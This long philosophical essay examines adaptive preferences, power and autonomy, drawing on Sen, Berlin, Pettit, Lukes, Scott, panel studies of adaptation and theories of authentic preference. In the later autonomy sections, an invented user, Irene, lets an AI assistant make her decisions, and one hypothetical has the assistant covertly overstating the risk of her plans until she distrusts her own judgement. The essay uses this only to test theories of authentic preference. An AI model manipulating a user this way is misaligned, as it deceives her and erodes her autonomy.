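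If Baber is right about Jayamma, a better job is enough to help her, but if Nussbaum is right, she may also need to meet women who have demanded equal pay and got it. Either way, she had little power, because she could not win promotion or decide how her household spent its money.

### Could a slave become free by wanting less?

A similar problem arises from defining a person as free to the extent that nothing stops her from doing what she wants. A slave whose master confines him to an estate is unfree if he wants to leave, but on this definition he can become free by deciding he would rather stay.

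Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, came close to this definition in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) but corrected it in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). If freedom meant satisfying desires, he observed, he could make people free by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. In the lecture, he had already compared a person who escapes frustration by giving up his desires to a man who cures the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg.

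Berlin's solution was to count options whether or not the person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains negative liberty, the kind Berlin was defending, as the number of doors open to a person. If the slave may stay on the estate but may not move to the town or go to sea, one door is open and two are shut, and both stay shut even after he loses interest in the town.

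Measuring freedom by counting options is hard because some options matter far more than others. A man who may choose among forty kinds of soap but may not leave the estate is not freer than one who may leave but can buy only one kind. Berlin thought that the count could only be impressionistic, and that it should weight each option by its importance in a person's plan of life. But if the slave's own plan sets the weights, adaptation can again raise his measured freedom, because once he has planned his whole life around the estate, access to the town hardly matters to him. Berlin also mentioned the value that a society places on different options, which would keep some weight on access to the town, but only if the rest of the society has not adapted too.

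Pettit, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), argued that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose the slave still wants to leave, and he flatters his master until the master grows fond of him and lets him go to the town or to sea whenever he likes. All three doors are now open, so by Berlin's count the slave is as free as anyone with the same three options. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that the slave could free himself by wanting to stay. In both cases the slave has adjusted himself to a master who still has the same power over him. Pettit concludes that a person is free only if the doors are open and nobody has the power to shut them at will.

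Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of the negative view, reply that Pettit's count of the slave's options is incomplete. The slave can go to the town if he flatters his master, but he can't go to the town and also insult him. Counting such combinations of actions shows that he has fewer options than a free man. This answers Pettit's example well, but the two sides still disagree about a master so reliably kind that he would put up with insults too. Carter and Kramer would count that slave as almost entirely free, while Pettit would not, because the master could still change his mind.

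The kind master is the more troubling case for anyone who judges power from contentment. His slave may be sincerely happy and have a wide range of options, including the things he most wants to do, so his happiness does not come from adapting to a lack of options. But he has no way to stop his master from taking those options away. A survey of his satisfaction would not reveal this, and a simple list of his present opportunities might not either.

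### Shaping wants and performing consent

A slave who depends on his master's goodwill also has a reason to look happier than he is. Political scientists therefore disagree about why subordinates seem content. Lukes thinks power may have shaped what they want, while James Scott thinks they are often acting.

In the second edition of *Power* (2005), Lukes answered Elster, who had doubted that rulers can produce contentment in their subjects and argued that they would defeat their own purpose by trying. Lukes sees no reason why people could not deliberately teach others to accept their place, though he agrees that anyone who claims this has happened must produce evidence. He also thinks that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. He suggests that feedback might explain why subjects' desires suit their rulers, which is the kind of explanation Elster had asked for.

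Lukes finds a mechanism in John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that men wanted the woman closest to them to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". He argued that a wife depended on her husband for every pleasure and could generally achieve her social ambitions only through him, so being attractive to men became the main aim of girls' education. Men then taught women that meekness was attractive. This explains why women might sincerely want to submit, and it identifies people who benefited from their submission and helped to bring it about. It also partly answers Elster's objection, because a girl may come to want what her teachers praise even if they praise it on purpose.

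Lukes is more critical of explanations that leave out such steps. He complains that words like "socialisation" and "internalisation" often hide the lack of an explanation of how a norm becomes somebody's desire. The same complaint applies to the idea that power can shape wants unintentionally, unless one can say how. In Walter's case, the process Elster described could supply the missing step, and Lukes could still call the result an effect of power if losing the vote was against Walter's interests.

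Scott replies in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that subordinates who seem content often are not. He studied slaves, serfs, untouchables and colonial subjects, among others. He calls what these people say and do in front of their masters the public transcript, and it is full of deference. Among themselves, in slave quarters or taverns, they share complaints, jokes and hopes of revenge, which he calls the hidden transcript. Historians mostly have records of the public transcript, so they easily conclude that subordinates accepted their position.

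People with a hidden transcript also act on it. Scott lists foot-dragging, dissimulation and false compliance among the weapons of relatively powerless groups. A field hand who works slowly and pretends to be stupid avoids open defiance, which his master could punish, but his behaviour still shows a want he does not voice.

Scott rejects two theories of false consciousness. According to the thick theory, subordinates consent to their position because they believe in the values that justify it. According to the thin theory, they are only resigned to it, because they believe it is natural and inevitable. He points out against both that slaves and peasants often imagined a world in which they were free or in charge, and sometimes revolted to bring it about. Nearly all these revolts failed, so he thinks the rebels, if anything, had too much hope.

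Lukes accepts much of this evidence but not Scott's conclusion. Evidence that many slaves were pretending does not show that nobody consents or is resigned. Most of Scott's cases also come from societies where coercion was open and brutal, and where people had somewhere private to talk. Scott suggests that a severe threat gives people reason enough to obey, so they need not persuade themselves that obedience is right. If so, people are more likely to come to believe in an arrangement when the pressure on them is mild, and Scott's cases are least informative about such arrangements. Lukes does not think this suggestion is obviously true, but he suspects that the choice of cases favoured Scott's thesis.

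Scott also recommends treating compliance as a tactic even when there is no direct evidence of what subordinates say in private. Lukes objects that this assumes the answer. An observer who treats every sign of contentment as a performance will never find a contented subordinate, which is the same fault that Polsby found in talk of real interests. Scott does grant that subordinates may come to accept their position if they have a chance of rising out of it, or if they live somewhere, such as a thought-reform camp, where they can't speak freely to anyone.

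Where records of private talk survive, researchers can use them to test whether public contentment is sincere. *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation*, in American Anthropologist, explains that Scott compares what people say in private with what they say in public. The more the two differ, the less people have accepted the views of those who dominate them. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they accept those views, because they may be sincere or may not trust the researcher. Members of the group may also differ among themselves.

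### Being content, appearing content and being resigned

Three people who do not complain may be in different states of mind. One may be content. Another may appear content but secretly want the arrangement changed. The third may be resigned, meaning she would prefer something else but has stopped expecting it.

| | Does she want a change? | What she tells the person in charge | What she tells a trusted friend | What she does when offered a safe alternative |
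|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No | That she is satisfied | That she is satisfied | May turn it down |
| Appearing content | Yes | That she is satisfied | That she resents her position | Takes it |
| Resigned | Yes, but she thinks it impossible | Little or nothing | That nothing can be done | Takes it once she believes it is real |

Resignation is easy to confuse with adaptation, because both begin with the belief that something is out of reach. A resigned person still wants it but has lost hope of getting it, while a person with an adaptive preference no longer wants it. As Baber describes her, Jayamma is calmly resigned. In Nussbaum's account, she is harder to classify. She accepts her pay because it can't be changed, which sounds like resignation, but she doesn't wish for anything else or think that anyone has wronged her.

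Neither a private conversation nor a believable offer reliably shows whether a content person has adapted, and neither shows how much power they have. Ruth, the committee member, belongs in the top row of the table, and so does Walter if he has really stopped wanting his vote.

Lukes also thinks that the categories of "consent" and "resignation" are too crude for the many religious and moral ideas that have made powerlessness tolerable, or even desirable. He cites Friedrich Nietzsche's story of how slaves in the Roman Empire created a new morality that treated their impotence as goodness of heart and their lowliness as humility. Nietzsche was writing polemic rather than careful history, but the response he imagined is recognisable. People who think this way are proud of qualities that their position forced on them, and may pity their masters for lacking them.

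People can also move from one state to another, or be in two at once. Scott considered and rejected the idea that people who have to wear a mask eventually find that their faces have grown to fit it. Lukes asks why anyone should have to choose between the mask and the face. A tenant may start praising her landlord because she is afraid of losing her flat, and ten years later half believe what she says. A researcher who won her trust in the first year would have heard a list of complaints. In the tenth year, the researcher might hear only that the landlord is not a bad man, and the tenant might not know how far she means it.

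## How far people in fact adapt

Sen's argument begins with the psychological claim that people who stay deprived for a long time come to want less. Whether surveys support this claim depends on what they measure. A person's feelings are her moods from hour to hour, while her life satisfaction is her judgement of her life as a whole, usually given as a number. Her aspirations are what she hopes for or would consider enough, and her preferences are what she would choose. Any of these can adapt without the others. For example, a widower may recover his spirits within a few years and still prefer that his wife had lived. Most of the evidence concerns life satisfaction, so it bears only indirectly on adaptive preferences.

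### The widows of Singur

In a survey near Calcutta that Sen made famous, far fewer widows than widowers called their health ill or indifferent. Lal and Seal (1949) reported the survey in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum adds in *Women and Human Development* that the few widows who reported a problem all chose "ill" rather than "indifferent".

The survey asked people how healthy they were, which is a factual question. A widow who was ill but thought she was well had a false belief about her body, and she may have wanted good health as much as anyone. Her case is closer to the fox believing that the grapes are sour than to the fox changing what he values.

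The gap could also have other causes. Widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so many of the men still widowed in 1944 may have been too sick to find a wife. Wives were usually younger than their husbands, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers. Some widows may have seen no point in complaining to an official. Without earlier answers for comparison, the survey can't separate these explanations from Sen's.

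Sen's reading also requires that the widows were in fact no healthier than the widowers. Present-day evidence makes this plausible, but it is indirect. *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India* (Hossain, 2024) finds that widows and widowers who live alone both face food insecurity and abuse, and that the widows are more vulnerable.

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian and colleagues (2009) examined three national surveys of India from the 1990s and 2000s. People with no schooling reported more sickness and worse health than the most educated, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deprivation generally stopped people from noticing illness. People with no schooling may still have understated how ill they were, but not by enough to hide the difference. So although Singur is a striking example of what Sen had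 in mind, it is weak evidence that such cases are common.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known study of adaptation, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), was small. It compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Participants reported how happy they were and how much pleasure they took in ordinary events, such as talking with a friend, so the study measured feelings rather than preferences.

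The lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events. The psychologists had predicted both results, reasoning that a great stroke of luck makes small pleasures seem dull by contrast and that people get used to whatever the money buys.

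The study's figures don't show that people return to the same level of happiness whatever happens to them, though many writers have since cited it as proof of this. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, which was above the middle of the scale but well below the comparison group. With 22 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences between winners and others, of at least about 0.85 of a standard deviation. And since nobody had interviewed these people before their win or accident, the study could not show whether they had returned to their earlier level of happiness.

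Replication Index (2026) objects more generally that the theory behind the study can't explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who are still happy together after fifty years.

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, avoid the worst of these problems because they record how satisfied people were before the loss. *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (Lucas, 2007) used two of them to follow 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for somewhat shorter periods. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and how severe the disability was, and recovered little afterwards.

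Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does happiness adapt?*, also used British panel data but estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the initial fall, with less recovery from more severe disabilities. The two papers disagree about how much people recover, but neither found that they recover completely.

People also adapt only partly to unemployment. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas et al., 2004) studied more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their old level even after finding work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell, which suggests that they had not learned to expect less from the labour market.

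Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to baseline in Britain*, found that people's life satisfaction recovered quickly and fully after widowhood and divorce, but not after they became unemployed. Widows whose satisfaction recovered presumably still wished their husbands were alive, so even a full recovery in a panel study does not show that anyone's preferences have adapted.

### Poverty and income

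Sen was writing about poverty, and the largest panel study of it counts against a simple version of his claim. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and it fell further the poorer they were. There was little evidence that it rose again while they remained poor.

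In an earlier version of the work, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) studied 42,500 people and found that those who had once been poor were less satisfied than others even after they had left poverty. Among people with the same number of spells in poverty, those whose spells had come one after another were less satisfied. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty lowers people's standards, since someone used to living on very little should then be very satisfied with an ordinary income.

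The German results don't refute Sen, because he was writing about people with no realistic hope of change. Germans who became poor had usually known something better, and they lived in a rich country where many of their neighbours still had it. Sen's argument is mainly about the woman who was born poor and has stayed poor. Long panels can't measure how she reacts to poverty, because that would require a record of her life before it began.

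Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, tested the idea differently. She used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey, in which people reported how they felt about their finances, and compared people with the same current income but different income histories.

Suppose Ann, Brian and Carol all have £20,000 a year. Ann has had that income for a decade, Brian used to have £30,000, and Carol used to have £10,000. If people kept judging their income by what they used to have, Brian would be the least satisfied and Carol the most. If they fully adapted, all three would be equally satisfied. Burchardt found that over several years people got used to having more but not fully to having less. People like Carol were no more satisfied than people like Ann, while people like Brian were less satisfied.

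Over a single year, people whose income had fallen were less satisfied than those with a steady income, but so were people whose income had risen. Burchardt concluded that the short-term results gave no firm evidence of adaptation and that income is a poor proxy for satisfaction.

Her long-term results support Sen's conclusion about measurement, because three people with the same money gave different answers, and an official who relied on those answers would help Brian before Ann. But Sen's premise is about deprivation, and the adaptation she found was mostly to gains. *People do not adapt*, a later analysis of British and German panel data, disputes even the adaptation to gains. It measured satisfaction with life as a whole rather than with income, so both results could be right.

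Aspirations seem to rise with income. In *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, Stutzer (2004) used Swiss survey data on the incomes people considered adequate. Richer people named higher figures, as did people who lived in richer communities. At any given income, people who named higher figures were less satisfied. The result fits Sen's picture of poor people who aspire to little. But the data compare different people at one time, and a poor person who calls a small income adequate may be reporting what he could manage on rather than what he would like.

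### Why disabled people report good lives

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. The paradox is that most outsiders would expect far fewer. But almost half of the group rated theirs lower, so the finding does not show that disability makes no difference to how people rate their lives.

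Outsiders are still pessimistic about life with a disability. Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care*, and 82.4% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

High ratings also appear among people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little except their eyes. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (Bruno et al., 2011) analysed answers from 65 of them, of whom 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier. Many of the people the researchers contacted never replied, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to reply.

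One explanation is that people adapt. After an injury, a person gradually cares less about what she can no longer do and more about what she still can, and she ends up nearly as satisfied as before. The fall and partial recovery that Oswald and Powdthavee found would fit this explanation.

She may also have started to use the rating scale differently. Before her accident she might have rated an ordinary week 7 out of 10. After months in hospital have taught her how bad a week can be, she might also give a 7 to a week that feels somewhat worse. Researchers can check for this by asking her to rate short descriptions of other people's lives, before and after. If she rates the same descriptions higher than she used to, she is using the scale differently. Bruno and colleagues instead tried to fix the ends of the scale by asking each patient to compare the present with the best time of his life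 before the illness and the worst time he had ever known. This makes a patient's answers easier to interpret, but his worst time may have been during the illness itself.

Outsiders may instead be mistaken about what disability is like. A doctor who imagines being paralysed thinks about stairs and hospital beds, and forgets that a paralysed person spends much of the day as he does, talking to people, reading, or worrying about money. If so, there may be nothing to adapt to. Someone born deaf never lost her hearing and may never have wanted it, which is part of why the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's contentment as suspect.

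Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, provided evidence on all three. They gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them many times over a week to record their current mood. They found no evidence that the patients' moods were worse on average. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients did, so they were wrong about how patients feel. The patients may still have changed how they use the rating scale, but this is less likely than in a survey of life satisfaction, because people can report their current mood without comparing it with the rest of their lives.

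Patients who say they are happy may still want to be well. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses people with colostomies, who wear a bag because part of their bowel no longer works. These patients report being about as happy as other people. But when researchers asked how much of their remaining life they would give up to have a normal bowel again, they offered around 15%, which is 18 months for someone with ten years left. Their feelings had adapted, but their preference for a normal bowel had adapted only partly, if at all, and an observer could not have learned this from their reported happiness alone.

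Similarly, Baber reads Jayamma as still preferring a better job while feeling no frustration about the one she had. This suggests that some people who seem to have adapted would say they preferred something else if asked what they would choose. The colostomy patients could answer that question easily because they remembered normal health, but a person who had never known the alternative would find it harder.

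### Whether disadvantaged people defend the system

People might also adapt by coming to think that their position is fair. In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see their society's arrangements as fair and legitimate, even somewhat to their own detriment. In *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, Jost (2021) traces the puzzle back to Étienne de la Boétie, a sixteenth-century law student who wondered why whole nations put up with a tyrant whose only power is what they give him.

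The theory's most surprising prediction is that people at the bottom of a society should defend the system more strongly than people at the top. A rich man can think well of himself, his group and his society without conflict. A poor man who thinks well of himself and his group has to explain why his society treats them badly. He can escape that discomfort by deciding that society is fair, and because he has more discomfort to escape than the rich man, he has more reason to defend the system. The mechanism resembles Elster's, except that people change a belief about fairness instead of a want.

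Jost, Pelham and colleagues tested this in five US national surveys and reported support for it in *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* (2003). Low-income respondents were more likely than high-income ones to say that large pay differences are needed to make people work hard. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than high-income Latinos did. Low-income respondents and African Americans were more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and the media to criticise the government. People who believed more strongly that society rewards merit were also more satisfied with their own finances.

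That last finding comes closest to contentment, but it is a correlation, and the causation could go in either direction. People who are doing well have a reason to think society rewards merit.

In *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, Brandt (2013) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 151,794 respondents from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. In most of his analyses, disadvantaged people saw the system as less legitimate than advantaged people did, or about equally legitimate. The theory predicts the strongest effect in countries with more inequality and more civil liberties, but he found little or no sign of this. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Brandt's paper as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

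*The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) similarly found that low-status Americans were more likely than high-status ones to notice that the system falls short of its ideals, and were more dissatisfied with it. They often endorsed those ideals, mainly because they wanted society to live up to them. An interviewer could therefore mistake a poor man's praise of hard work and fair rewards for a defence of his society when he meant it as a criticism.

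Newer studies support Brandt's finding. For *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020), Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues asked 12,788 people in 30 countries to place themselves on a ladder from 1 to 10 according to their money, education and job, and measured how fair and trustworthy they found their society. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people on the top rung rated their society 0.152 higher than people on the bottom rung, or about 0.017 per rung. The researchers also tested eight conditions that might reverse this relationship, including low self-esteem and a strongly meritocratic culture, but none did.

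One of those conditions is especially relevant to adaptation, which is supposed to start when people think nothing better is available. The gap between high- and low-status people was smaller among those who thought status differences would be hard to change. That could happen if hopelessness made people at the bottom more accepting, but also if it made people at the top more critical. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the psychologists used only the standard scale of system justification.

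Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, registered their predictions and then analysed an existing survey of 24,009 people in 42 countries. People with higher incomes and more education were slightly more likely to think their society fair. So were people whose preferred party was in power, whether left or right. Both results suggest that people tend to approve of a system when it is working for them.

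Most of the samples in the 2020 study consisted of university students, and its average respondent was on the sixth rung of the ladder. The 2024 study's survey recruited people through a commercial panel. Neither study is likely to have reached many people as poor as the villagers Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh.

Jost's theory still has partial support from *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, which drew on 715,721 online participants in 14 nations. On tests that measure how quickly people associate a group with good or bad words, members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the more advantaged group. But favouring a group in this way is very different from believing, on reflection, that one's own position is fair.

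Van der Toorn and colleagues (2015), in *A Sense of Powerlessness Fosters System Justification*, applied the claim to power instead of status. In a national sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In experiments, people prompted to feel powerless justified the social system more. The proposed reason is that trusting whoever is in charge restores some feeling of control. If this holds up, it is more worrying than the original hypothesis, because taking power from people would make them approve more of those who took it. But the experiments created a passing feeling in a laboratory, which may have little in common with years of real dependence.

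Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, combined 84 papers with 395,855 participants to test a related prediction. If loyalty to one's own group competes with loyalty to the system, then low-status people who identify strongly with their group should justify the system less. Across all the studies, group identification and system justification were unrelated in low-status groups, with an average correlation of about 0.01. When status differences were stable or seemed legitimate, low-status people who identified more with their group justified the system more. The psychologists favor the explanation that people support a system when they think it serves their group, for example because they hope to rise within it.

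These studies contradict the claim that the disadvantaged defend the system more than the advantaged do. Many poor people may still think their society is fair, even if rich people are more likely to think so. Lukes's argument requires only that some such poor people exist, which is consistent with the surveys. But the surveys do make it unlikely that disadvantage generally leads people to support the arrangements that disadvantage them.

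### Some losses fade more than others

People adapt partially, and how far depends on the loss. In the panel studies, life satisfaction recovered after bereavement, recovered only in part after unemployment, and hardly recovered during poverty. Estimates of recovery after disability range from almost none to about half. Feelings can recover further than satisfaction, as they seem to have done among the dialysis patients, and people can still prefer what they lost after both have recovered.

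A sharp drop in satisfaction is often good evidence that people have lost something, and in many cases satisfaction stays low for years. This makes surveys more informative than Sen's argument might suggest. There is least evidence about people who have never known anything better, because the panel studies mostly cannot assess them.

There is also little evidence about losses of influence. The studies of poverty, unemployment and disability followed people whose loss affected them every day, through unpaid bills, empty mornings or stairs that were hard to climb. A tenant who loses her vote on the roof may notice the loss twice a year. She might get used to it much faster than she would to losing her job. Or she might barely notice it at all, as Greta did, in which case her satisfaction wouldn't drop.

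## Tests of whether a preference is a person's own

Even if a survey found Walter as satisfied as he was before he lost his vote, it would not show whether his new preference for staying at home was his own. Philosophers call a preference authentic if it passes a stated test for being the person's own. A preference is manufactured if an outside influence produced it in a way that makes it fail that test. Philosophers disagree about which test to use, so the same preference can be authentic on one account and manufactured on another.

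Freedom from influence can't be the test of whether a preference is a person's own, because nobody would pass it. People learn what to want from parents, friends and books. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites critics who say that even the language people reflect in is a social product. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin said that a theory of autonomy must distinguish influences that subvert a person's judgement, such as hypnosis, from those that improve it. He wanted a principle for this rather than a list of examples, but admitted that he had no such principle.

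Three cases help to compare the principles philosophers have proposed. One is Aesop's fox, assuming he can reflect on his wants.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) retells another case, which Marilyn Friedman described in 1986. A wife's upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences.

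The third is Irene, an invented user of an AI assistant. She used to decide for herself how to spend her money, which jobs to apply for and when to see her friends. After two years with the assistant, she prefers to let it decide.

### Approving of what one wants

Harry Frankfurt and Dworkin both thought a preference is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection. Frankfurt contrasted second-order desires, like those that guide Elster's character planner, with first-order ones, such as a craving for a cigarette. A smoker who wishes the craving did not move her is at odds with herself. Frankfurt held that a person's will is her own when she wants to act on the desire that moves her and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences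 and values.

Philosophers call this kind of test content-neutral because it places no limits on what a person may want. A nun who has promised obedience can pass it as easily as someone who takes orders from nobody.

If someone asks the fox whether he is happy to have lost interest in the grapes, he will say yes, because he now thinks they are sour. He therefore passes the test, even though his approval rests on the same change of mind as his preference.

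When a wife wishes to be obedient but is reluctant to wash the dishes, a test that favours higher-order preferences counts the wish as her own and the reluctance as an intrusion. Friedman thought this was the wrong way round. The wife might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to give up her wish to be obedient, because her upbringing produced that wish.

A defender of the test could ask whether the wife approves of her wish to be obedient. But her upbringing may have shaped that approval too, and asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same doubt again, which is known as the regress problem. To stop at any level, the defender has to explain why a judgement at that level deserves more trust than her plain dislike of washing up.

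Frankfurt's requirement of wholeheartedness doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses the Deferential Wife, a character invented by Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as unimportant. Andrea Westlund points out that this woman has no mixed feelings about her role, so she seems to satisfy Frankfurt's condition. The wife in Friedman's example still has some resistance, and she would pass the test more easily if her parents had trained her more thoroughly.

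Friedman still used endorsement as a test, however. In a 2003 book, she argued that a woman who stays with an abusive husband for religious reasons can be acting autonomously if those reasons reflect what she cares about most. She added that people's reflections are less reliable under coercion, and that a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy is more autonomous than one who accepts them.

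Irene also passes. She says that the assistant spares her much worry and that its decisions usually turn out better than hers did. Whether passing shows that her preference is her own depends partly on what it means to identify with a preference. If it means only admitting that one has the preference, an addict can identify with his craving. The test excludes too much if identifying means approving, because a woman may wish she were less stubborn although her stubbornness is plainly part of her.

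### Learning where a preference came from

Alfred Mele devised two cases to show that approving of a preference is not enough to make it one's own. Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily long hours, and she came to value this life through years of her own choices. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values and remove the ones that compete with them. The next morning Beth reflects on her life, finds that nothing matters to her as much as philosophy, and embraces her work wholeheartedly.

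Ann and Beth now have matching values and both approve of them, so both pass the endorsement test. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023), philosophers who define autonomy by how well a person's motives fit together usually accept the awkward result that someone like Beth is autonomous. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that Beth is autonomous has a reason to look at her history.

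John Christman proposed two versions of a historical test, and both apply only to people who are competent to reflect:

- In his version of 1991, a preference is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- In his version of 2009, it is authentic if critical reflection on how it developed would not alienate her from it. She is alienated if she judges the preference negatively or reacts to it with negative feelings.

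The versions can give different answers about Beth. Before the brainwashing, she had other interests and would surely have resisted losing them, so she fails the earlier version. The later version depends on how she would react now. She might be horrified, but she might also be grateful to the dean, because philosophy is now all she cares about and she thinks of her old hobbies as wasted time. She therefore passes the later version if the brainwashing was thorough enough.

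Historical theories can avoid this result by requiring that the person's reflection be free of distorting influences. They then need a way to recognise distortion without relying on what she thinks of it. Mele does this by checking whether a person acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, as Beth did while she slept.

Under Christman's later version of the test, whether the fox's preference is his own depends on how he would feel about its origin. A proud fox would be ashamed to learn that he despised the grapes only because he couldn't jump high enough, so he would fail. An easy-going fox with the same preference and history would be glad that he had stopped wanting something he couldn't have, so he would pass. This makes sense if people may set their own standards for how their wants should arise, but it means the test does not treat adaptation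 as a fault in itself.

Paul Benson objects that the test is too easy to pass for people with deeply ingrained values. His example is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson argues that she absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. The wife in Friedman's example might likewise see exactly how she came to value obedience and say that her mother had brought her up properly.

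For Irene, the result depends on what a record of the past two years contains. If she tried the assistant on small decisions, found that it did well and gradually gave it larger ones, she would have little reason to object. She might be furious to learn that it had kept describing her plans as riskier than they were, until she stopped trusting them. But if she no longer trusts her judgement at all, she might say that the assistant had been right to discourage her, in which case she passes Christman's later version for the same reason as a grateful Beth.

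### Influences that work only while hidden

Colburn's test does not depend on whether a person minds how she was influenced. He developed it to repair Elster's account, in which adaptation undermines autonomy but character planning, deliberately reshaping one's wants, does not. Elster never managed to define autonomy, so he couldn't explain the difference. Colburn considers and rejects three readings of Elster's contrast.

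The first reading, that adaptation is a purely causal process, does not distinguish it from character planning, which also has causes. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) gives the example of a person who hears Handel's music and wants to hear more. Sound waves and nerve cells caused the desire, yet it is healthy. It would be just as healthy if a friend had lent him the recording in the hope of getting him hooked, so another person's influence does not by itself make a desire unhealthy either.

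Another possible test is whether the preference adapted unconsciously, but most desires arise without conscious effort. People seldom set out to become hungry or sleepy, and it would be absurd to say that eating and sleeping therefore threaten their autonomy.

The remaining reading is that higher-order preferences shape lower ones in character planning, while mere drives shape them in adaptation. Colburn thinks this is the most promising of the three readings but gives counterexamples in both directions. The wife in Friedman's example might unconsciously suppress her dislike of washing up because of her higher-order wish to be obedient. The reading would count this as character planning, even if that wish was an adaptation to a society with little to offer independent women. Conversely, a man who is always hungry may deliberately learn to like cheap food so that he can eat more of it. He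 is clearly planning, although an ordinary first-order desire guides him.

Colburn proposes instead that the fault is covert influence. A preference has a covert explanation if that explanation is necessarily hidden from the person, because it would stop being the right explanation if she knew about it. In his 2011 paper, he said that a preference must be free of covert influence to be independent, but left open whether independence required anything else. In his 2015 chapter, he said that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation.

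He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream on the screen, and people in the audience want ice cream in the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious. If the manager tells them about the adverts, some may still want it, but the explanation must change. Either they have their own reasons for eating ice cream, or they now have an unwelcome craving that they disown. The adverts alone can explain a sincere preference only while the audience doesn't know about them.

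According to Colburn, a person's own explanation of a commitment is normally part of the true explanation. A man who practises the harp says that he wants to fulfil an old ambition, and an observer would say the same. A woman brainwashed by a cult says that she has seen the light, but an observer who knew the facts would cite the brainwashing instead. Since something she can't know about explains her commitment, she has not decided for herself.

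The fox fails this test. He explains his preference by saying that the grapes are sour, and he couldn't go on believing this if he knew that his only reason for it was that they were out of reach. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is, but this distinction is too sharp. A fox might notice that he stopped wanting grapes because the vine was too high, accept this, and remain uninterested, and his preference would still be adaptive. Colburn could reply that the fox now has a reason of his own, since wanting the grapes would be pointless. But then some preferences that began as adaptations pass the test as soon as their owners understand and accept them.

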